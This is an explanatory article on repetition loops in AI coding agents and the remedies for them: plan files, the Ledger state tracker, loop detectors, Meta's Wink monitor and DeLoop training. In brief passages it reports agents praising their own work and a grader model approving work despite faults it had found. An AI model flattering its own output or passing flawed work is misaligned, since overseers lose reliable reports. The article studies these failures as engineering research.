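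### What Claude Code and Codex provide

Claude Code's task list serves as a reminder to the model, which marks each item as pending, in progress or completed and can delete items it no longer needs. Anthropic now provides the list by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models because, it says, newer models track multi-step work without it. The documentation doesn't compare success rates with and without the list, and no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of marking items as completed.

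Written rules are more likely than ordinary messages to survive compaction. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, the scaffold loads project-wide rules at the start of a session and reinserts them after each compaction. A decision the agent made only in conversation survives if the summary includes it.

For longer work in Codex, OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends either a planning mode, in which the agent gathers information and asks questions before it writes code, or a template called PLANS.md. In *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, a user of OpenAI's forum reconstructed the template from images of the talk, with Google's Gemini filling in the last four sections. This version has the agent keep a progress record and a decision log, so that an agent with no memory of the work could continue from the file alone. OpenAI calls a similar set-up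 a "lightweight contract", although the plan does not bind an agent that can revise it.

Claude Code saves a checkpoint of the code before each user prompt, and the user, not the agent, chooses which one to restore. A long run that starts from one prompt therefore has only one checkpoint, from before any of the work. That checkpoint would not have contained the correct Django fix that Qwen3-32B wrote and later broke. Recovering such fixes, as Kim and colleagues did with five of them, requires saving the code during the run.

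These checkpoints also omit files that the agent changed through shell commands. Restoring a checkpoint can leave a mixture of old and new code, which might fail tests that either version would have passed.

Anthropic's engineers have built stricter systems for work lasting several hours. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, describes one from November 2025 in which an initial agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. The engineers stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it in that form.

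In a later design, the working agent and a second agent agree before each stage on what counts as finished. The second agent then tests and grades the work, and the stage fails if any grade falls below a fixed threshold. Anthropic separated the roles because agents tend to praise their own work, so a scaffold that refused to reopen items the working agent had marked as completed could lock in mistakes. The grader was unreliable too. It would find real faults and then reason that it should approve the work anyway.

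When Claude Opus 4.6 became available, an Anthropic engineer removed the division into stages because the model could work coherently without it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that scaffolds are built around weaknesses that later models may not have. These are engineers' judgements from a few projects rather than measured effects, but because of them we shouldn't assume that scaffolds tested on older models will still help.

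### Tracking what the agent has already done

The strongest evidence for any of these devices comes from Ledger, a software layer between an agent and its tools. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, designed it to record which lines of each file the agent has seen, which files it has changed and which commands it has run. Each file has a counter that goes up whenever the agent edits that file, and a global counter goes up after any edit. If neither counter has changed since the agent read some code, the code it saw is still current. Keeping the record requires no extra calls to the model.

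Ledger uses the record twice in each step. Before the model chooses an action, Ledger adds a short summary to the end of the context. The summary gives the task, the most recently changed files, and what the agent has read and whether that information is still current. Ledger rebuilds the summary every time, so old versions don't accumulate.

After the model proposes a command, Ledger checks it against the record. If the command would reread unchanged code that is still in the agent's context, Ledger blocks it and points to the earlier output. If the agent reruns a test without having edited anything, Ledger runs it but adds a note that the test may repeat earlier work. If the agent tries a blocked read again, Ledger allows it.

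The researchers tested Ledger on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A repeated read is a request for unchanged code that the agent had already seen. The last column shows their counts of repeated reads divided by the number of model calls.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Repeated reads | Repeated reads per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 56.2% → 64.2% | −28.9% | −24.2% | 18 → 16 |
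| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% → 81.0% | −31.8% | −35.1% | 19 → 18 |
| Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 74.8% → 78.2% | −24.4% | −6.1% | 20 → 23 |

Success and cost improved in all three cases, but the effect on repetition is less clear. With MiniMax M2.5 in mini-SWE-agent, repeated reads fell by about as much as model calls did, so most of the drop came from shorter runs. In Codex, repeated read requests per model call rose. These figures count requests, so they may include reads that Ledger blocked.

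Wang and colleagues also tested the summary and the checks separately, which is the nearest thing to a comparison of reminding and binding.

| Version of Ledger | GPT-5 mini: tasks solved | GPT-5 mini: model calls | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5: model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 281 | 10,100 | 379 | 30,200 |
| Summary only | 320 | 8,900 | 385 | 21,300 |
| Checks only | 321 | 10,800 | 402 | 29,200 |
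| Both | 321 | 8,900 | 405 | 20,600 |

For GPT-5 mini, the summary worked as well as the checks. For MiniMax M2.5, the checks added far more solved tasks, but the summary saved far more calls. The researchers conclude that the checks produce most of the gain in success, but that conclusion is based on a 17-task gap for one model, and they ran each version only once.

The checks alone cut GPT-5 mini's cost by 34%, even though the model made more calls, because the provider could reuse more of its earlier computation. They cut MiniMax M2.5's cost by 10%, while the summary alone cut it by 25%.

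Ledger's summary helped, although lists of past actions in compacted summaries did little to prevent loops. Unlike those lists, Ledger's summary shows whether each earlier observation is still current, and it comes at the end of the context. Its position may matter because records seem to have less effect as more text follows them.

Ledger binds the agent only weakly and doesn't limit switching between approaches. It wouldn't flag the redundant final test in the date-parser run, because restoring fix A counts as an edit and raises the counters, even though the agent had already tested identical code.

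### Removing the plan and repeating it

A plan is much less useful when the agent has lost the observations that go with it. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model, on 30 household tasks in ALFWorld, running each task five times under each of four policies.

| What stayed in the context | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the four latest messages | 22.0% |
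| The same, with the plan always kept | 20.7% |
| The same, with occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan recovered none of the loss. With 150 runs per policy, chance alone could produce a gap of about nine points, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. The plans may also have contained little worth keeping, because agents wrote them early, before seeing much of the house. In a separate test on 30 tasks, repeatedly reinserting the plan changed the number solved by at most one. Neither test measured cost or repetition.

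The same researchers also measured how strongly a plan affects the model's later computation. They replayed recorded runs with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, then compared the model's internal activity just before each action. The difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means identical activity. This drop doesn't show that the model forgot the plan, because its later messages could restate parts of it in both versions. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead.

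General workflow plans have clearer benefits. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models and eight versions of its instructions. The standard plan has four stages: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Removing the plan lowered all four models' success rates, and repeating it every five steps raised them.

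Removing the plan had the opposite effect on repetition in the two DeepSeek models. Their runs were shorter and had fewer loops, but the agents often stopped too early and solved fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues did not report costs.

A bad plan can also create a loop. Excluding tasks with inconsistent results, each model solved between 4 and 16 tasks only without the plan. With the plan, the agents wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept patching the code and failing that test. Without it, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though they may have remembered the fix from their training data.

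Agents often did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Removing the reproduction stage, for example, lowered success for all four models. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is hard to interpret because the model sent badly formatted tool calls in 349 of the 497 tasks.

These plans cover the order of work, so an agent couldn't tell from a reminder of one whether to keep fix A or fix B, but it could from a log of rejected approaches. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic's agents for scientific computing keep such a log. A new session can learn from it that an earlier method was "too stiff" and start on the replacement without retrying the old one.

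*MemPlan* (2026) tests this idea with an agent that plans its way through text-based games. Without its memory of failures, the agent could still plan, but it went back to hypotheses that the game had already contradicted. This is the best evidence that a log of failures prevents returns to rejected ideas, but it comes from only seven tasks with three runs each.

### When the written record is out of date

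A written decision can outlast the reasons for it. Xu and Wu tested how coding agents handle this in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026). They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention, such as printing messages to the screen, while the existing code consistently used another, such as writing them to a log. They asked Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each.

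Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the outdated file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

The researchers repeated the experiment after adding one sentence to the user's instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency.

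| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex's choices that followed the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs by both agents that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Across both agents, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The runs also took slightly less time and fewer tool calls. The study did not measure repetition.

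Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. The scaffold presents the file as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower to protect against malicious text. Claude Code may have been acting coherently when it noticed the conflict and followed the file, because its scaffold tells the model that it must follow the file's instructions exactly.

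If this explanation is right, how much a plan file influences an agent depends on how the agent receives it. An agent might keep following a plan that the scaffold inserts as an instruction, even after test results have made the plan outdated. It might give the same plan too little weight if it opens it with a file-reading tool.

The instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so a rule favouring the code was bound to look good. If a team had just decided to replace printed messages with a log and had updated only the instruction file, the same rule would make agents keep using printed messages.

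### What commitment costs

Each device could also do harm in the date-parser run. Suppose fix B is better and its three test failures came from a mistake in the test setup. The plan file then directs the agent to the worse fix, the task list marks B as tried, and the log contains a convincing but false reason for rejecting it. If the scaffold automatically restores the saved version with the fewest failures, it will bring back A. The reopening rule does the most damage if it also stops the agent from rerunning B's tests, because rerunning them is how the agent would discover the mistake.

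Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often the log is wrong. Suppose an agent without the rule wastes 12 steps on mistaken switches when the log is right, and recovers without loss when it is wrong. An agent with the rule wastes nothing in the first case but loses its remaining 40 steps in the second. If q is the probability that the log is wrong, the rule saves steps on average only if

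12(1 − q) > 40q

or q is below about 23%. A softer rule could allow one rerun of B's tests from a saved version before closing the question. If that takes 3 steps and always reveals the mistake, it beats the strict rule whenever q is above 7.5%.

A detailed plan carries a similar risk because one early mistake can affect everything built on it. Anthropic had its planning agent specify what to build but leave most of the technical details to the agent doing the work.

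Holding an agent to its earlier decisions can also rule out better ideas. In the same engineer's design experiments, an agent spent nine rounds refining a website for a fictional Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it scrapped the design and rebuilt the site as a three-dimensional gallery visitors could walk through, which the engineer considered a creative leap. In other runs, the engineer often preferred a middle version to the last one. Saving every version suits such work better than a rule against reopening decisions, because the agent can try a new direction without losing the old one.

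## Loop detectors, limits and training against repetition

Training has reduced repeated actions much more than loop detectors have, but models that stopped looping didn't always solve more tasks. Detectors and limits are meant only to stop a run from wasting more steps once it has gone wrong. They need no information about the agent's plan or reasons.

### Detecting exact repeats

OpenHands applies its rule of four identical action–observation pairs by default. Its documentation lists four other triggers: three identical actions that end in errors, three messages in a row without progress, two action–observation pairs that keep alternating, and repeated context-window errors. Two actions match only if the tool, the content and the agent's written thought are the same. An agent could therefore repeat a command without triggering the four-pair rule if it explained the command differently each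 time.

The alternation rule would miss the reversal in the date-parser run, although it seems designed for reversals. The rule looks for two alternating pairs, but even if each switch takes a single edit, a round trip consists of four different pairs: install fix A, run the tests (one failure), install fix B, run the tests (three failures). The agent could therefore continue until it reached its step limit.

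A detector could catch this by comparing the code instead of the calls. It could record a fingerprint of the source files after every edit and flag any earlier version that reappears. But it would also flag the agent's first return to fix A, which was sensible, unless it took into account what the agent had learned in between.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has an optional detector that keeps counting even when the agent uses other tools between two identical calls, and resets only when the inputs change. This would catch the repeated test runs in the date-parser example. However, according to the published rules, the detector compares inputs and not results, so a productive cycle of editing and testing would also raise the count. Developers can choose a milder response for tools that can be called repeatedly without harm.

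Once the count is high enough, OpenRouter's software can block the call, end the run or hand the next turn to a stronger model. According to its documentation, blocking alone may achieve little, because the model can keep proposing the blocked call until some other limit ends the run.

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a guard in the open-source agent that becomes active after compaction and ends the run if the agent repeats a call and gets the same result. This guard is enabled by default, while OpenClaw's general loop detector is not.

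Users of the code editor Cursor have reported both missed loops and false alarms. In *Agent stuck in editing loop*, an agent kept trying to apply edits it had already made, and the loop detector didn't trigger. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a detector cut off a correct answer because of a long run of zeros in an internet address written in binary.

### Limits on turns and spending

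A limit on turns or spending stops a loop whatever form it takes. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, offers both. Without them, a run continues until the model ends it. But a limit can also stop an agent that is making slow progress. In the documentation's example, an agent needs four turns to fix a bug and report back, so a limit of two turns would end the run before the agent edited anything.

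A limit also has to cover the right part of the program. Suppose a program sends an agent's work back until it meets some standard, and the agent may take up to ten turns per attempt. The program can still loop indefinitely because the number of attempts is unlimited.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026) looked for missing loop limits in 6,549 Python projects that use language-model agents. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads source code without running it and maps the paths by which a model's output or a tool's result can lead to another model call, including paths hidden inside agent frameworks. It then looks for cycles that can repeatedly call a model or lengthen its context, and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole of each one.

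The tool found 340 suspicious cycles, and GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. One was in an assistant published by NVIDIA, which responded to every empty model reply by adding a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, with no limit on retries.

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the sample, though the tool misses some cases, including seven that the researchers found by checking alerts from two other methods. In a confirmed case, the software could run without end but hasn't necessarily done so. Hou and colleagues also exclude agents that make no progress within a working limit, so an agent that spent all of its 60 permitted steps switching between fixes wouldn't count.

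### Meta's system of automatic reminders

*Wink*, a February 2026 paper by engineers at Meta, describes a system that tries to correct agents while they work and reports on its use with the company's own coding agents. The engineers began with runs that users had disliked and sorted the problems into three categories. "Specification drift" covers ignored instructions and changes that nobody requested. "Reasoning problems" are loops, including repeated edits and long reasoning that makes no progress. "Tool call failures" are repeated mistakes in using tools.

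Language-model classifiers found at least one of these problems in 29.2% of 42,807 ordinary runs, and loops in 5.2%. The engineers tuned the classifiers to avoid false alarms, so the classifiers may have missed some loops. Loops were more common with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.6% of runs) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2%), although Opus followed instructions better. Users may have given Opus harder tasks.

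At regular intervals, a second model reads the run so far and looks for these problems while the agent keeps working. If the second model finds one, it writes advice, such as to reuse a file's contents instead of rereading it. The scaffold adds this advice to the agent's context as soon as it is ready, and the user doesn't see it. The advice sometimes arrives after the agent has recovered.

Another language model read up to 15 steps after each intervention in 10,554 runs to judge whether the agent had recovered. It counted an agent as recovered if the problem had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress.

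| Problem | Recovered, runs with one intervention | Recovered, runs with several | Share of runs with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 94.3% | 73.8% | 71% |
| Tool call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% | 37% |
| Specification drift | 87.8% | 78.5% | 47% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% | 51% |

The 90.9% figure overstates how well the system works. A run has only one intervention if the detector finds nothing to correct afterwards, so this group is mostly agents that recovered. The figures also lack a comparison group, and some agents would have recovered without advice. Loops seem to be the hardest problem to fix with one reminder, since 71% of the runs in that category had several reminders.

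Comparisons with a control group show smaller effects. In one test, the detector found a problem in 18.6% of its checks when it gave no advice and in 15.1% when it did. In a separate 15-day trial, the system cut tokens per session by 5.3% and engineer interventions by 4.2%. The engineers did not report the effect on loops alone or on whether the finished code was correct.

The most common reason agents failed to recover was that they ignored the system's advice, which accounted for 37% of the cases reviewed. Like a task list, the system only reminds the agent and doesn't force it to comply.

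### How DeLoop turns a loop into a training example

Chen and colleagues try to change what the model proposes in the first place. Their method, DeLoop, trains a model on its own loops and needs neither correct answers nor human labels:

1. Run the agent on training tasks, with compaction, and find every loop under the exact-match rule.
2. Save the context that the agent had just before each repeat.
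3. Label the repeated action as rejected.
4. Label as preferred the first later action in the same run that is a different call and not itself a loop. If there isn't one, discard the example.
5. Train the model to favour the preferred action over the rejected one in the saved context.

In the server-counting run described earlier, the rejected action is the repeated search, and the preferred action is the agent's later step of marking that server as visited. Failed runs can also provide useful pairs, and they supplied 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B.

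The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy of its original version. Let x be the saved context, y⁺ the preferred action and y⁻ the rejected one. If π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action and π₀ is the probability that the original gives to it, the loss for one pair is

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

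where σ is the logistic function. The first logarithm in the brackets measures how much more likely training has made the preferred action, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The loss is small when the first is much larger than the second. The constant β, set to 0.05 here, determines how large the gap must be.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred action and cuts that of the rejected action to a tenth, the bracket equals ln 20, or about 3, and the loss falls to 0.62. Because β is small, the model has to separate the two actions much further before the loss approaches zero.

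The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions, so the model can reduce it without making the preferred action more likely. Training mostly taught the model to avoid the rejected actions. Their average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6 in the training logs, while that of the preferred actions fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1.

The choice of preferred action still matters. When the researchers replaced it with a random earlier action from the same run, 41.9% of runs looped after training, compared with 5.7% for the original pairs. Training the model only to imitate the preferred actions left loops in 37.7% of runs.

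### Fewer loops without more solved tasks

The table shows results on CodeGym with compaction, before and after training each model on loops from its own runs.

| Model | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.00 → 4.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.51 → 5.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.15 → 14.95 |
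| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.28 → 8.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.54 → 8.82 |

The two models with the largest drops in looping gained the least. They were also the weakest to begin with, and their runs became about two-thirds shorter. Removing a loop helps only if the agent can do something useful with the steps it saves. Qwen3-8B could take up to 30 rounds per task, but after training it usually stopped after about five steps.

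This is partly because the preferred action in a training pair can be a final answer, even a wrong one. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, Qwen3-8B's most likely action was to submit an answer 3.6% of the time before training and 24.0% afterwards. It chose the action that had originally broken the loop about as often after training (19.2%) as before (20.8%).

Answering early didn't clearly reduce the number of tasks solved. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, the trained and untrained versions both succeeded in 30.1% of runs. The untrained version took 13.0 steps and the trained one 2.7, so the extra ten steps apparently didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate is −6.3 to +6.1 percentage points, so a modest gain or loss is still possible.

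The loop rate can be misleading on its own. When trained with a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it took an average of 1.6 steps and solved 19.3% of tasks, fewer than before training. Conversely, when Chen and colleagues trained the model only on pairs from other environments, it solved 31.3% of CodeGym tasks while still looping in 55.3% of runs.

Shorter runs don't account for all of the drop in looping. Among the sixth to tenth steps of Qwen3-8B's runs, the share that were loops fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

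### Blocking, reminding and penalising

Chen and colleagues also tested several alternatives on Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Remind the model when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |
| Have the model criticise its own work when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 |
| End the run when the model is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 |
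| Block duplicate calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Train with one loop-based reward per run | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.53 |
| Train with a penalty for each loop | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.39 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |
| DeLoop and the blocker | 1.3% | 27.7% | 4.84 |

The researchers ran most of the alternatives only once, on 300 tasks, so differences of a few points in success could be due to chance. The differences in looping are much larger. The per-step penalty comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and learns from their scores. The penalty marks actions to avoid but, unlike DeLoop, doesn't supply a better one. A single reward for the whole run works less well, perhaps because it doesn't show which step was the repeat.

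The blocker refuses any call that the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. The 5.7% in the table counts only calls that ran. The model still proposed a call that had already run in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and used just as many tokens.

This is evidence that lost memory isn't the whole cause. The agent got back the result it might have forgotten with each refusal, yet repeated proposals fell only from 5.29 to 4.77 per task. A learned habit or a failure to use information in the context would explain this. However, later compaction could have removed the returned results again, and the count includes both an agent's first repeat of a call and its later ones.

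The drop in loops after DeLoop training doesn't rule out missing memory as their cause. When the researchers deleted the record of an earlier call, the untrained model repeated the call in 53.3% of samples and the trained model in 20.7%. The trained model had no more information about the call, so training can evidently compensate for missing memory.

### Losing useful repeats

Both blocking and training can discourage checks that an agent needs. If a coding agent edited a file and reran its tests, this blocker would return the result from before the edit. Gao and colleagues found that models sometimes broke correct code after reading this kind of outdated report. Ledger avoids the problem by letting repeated tests run.

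DeLoop cut Qwen3-8B's loops per run by 97%, but it also cut repeats that returned something new by 83%, from about 1.6 per run to 0.3. As a share of steps, these useful repeats fell less, from 10.6% to 5.8%, because the runs also became much shorter. At points where an earlier call had returned a different result, so that trying it again was reasonable, the model did so in 36.1% of samples after training, down from 51.7% before.

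A penalty on repetition can teach an agent to skip checks that are worth making. Suppose repeating a check takes one step and has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise waste 20 steps. The check saves two steps on average, so the agent should make it. If training adds a penalty worth three steps whenever a repeat returns nothing new, the check's expected total rises from 1 step to 3.7 (1 + 0.9 × 3). This is more than the two steps it saves, so the agent learns to skip it.

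The labels can also be wrong, because the exact-match rule counts a test run as a loop even when the run shows that a new fix fails in the same way as an old one. If the agent then submitted its code, the training pair would teach the agent to submit new fixes without testing them.
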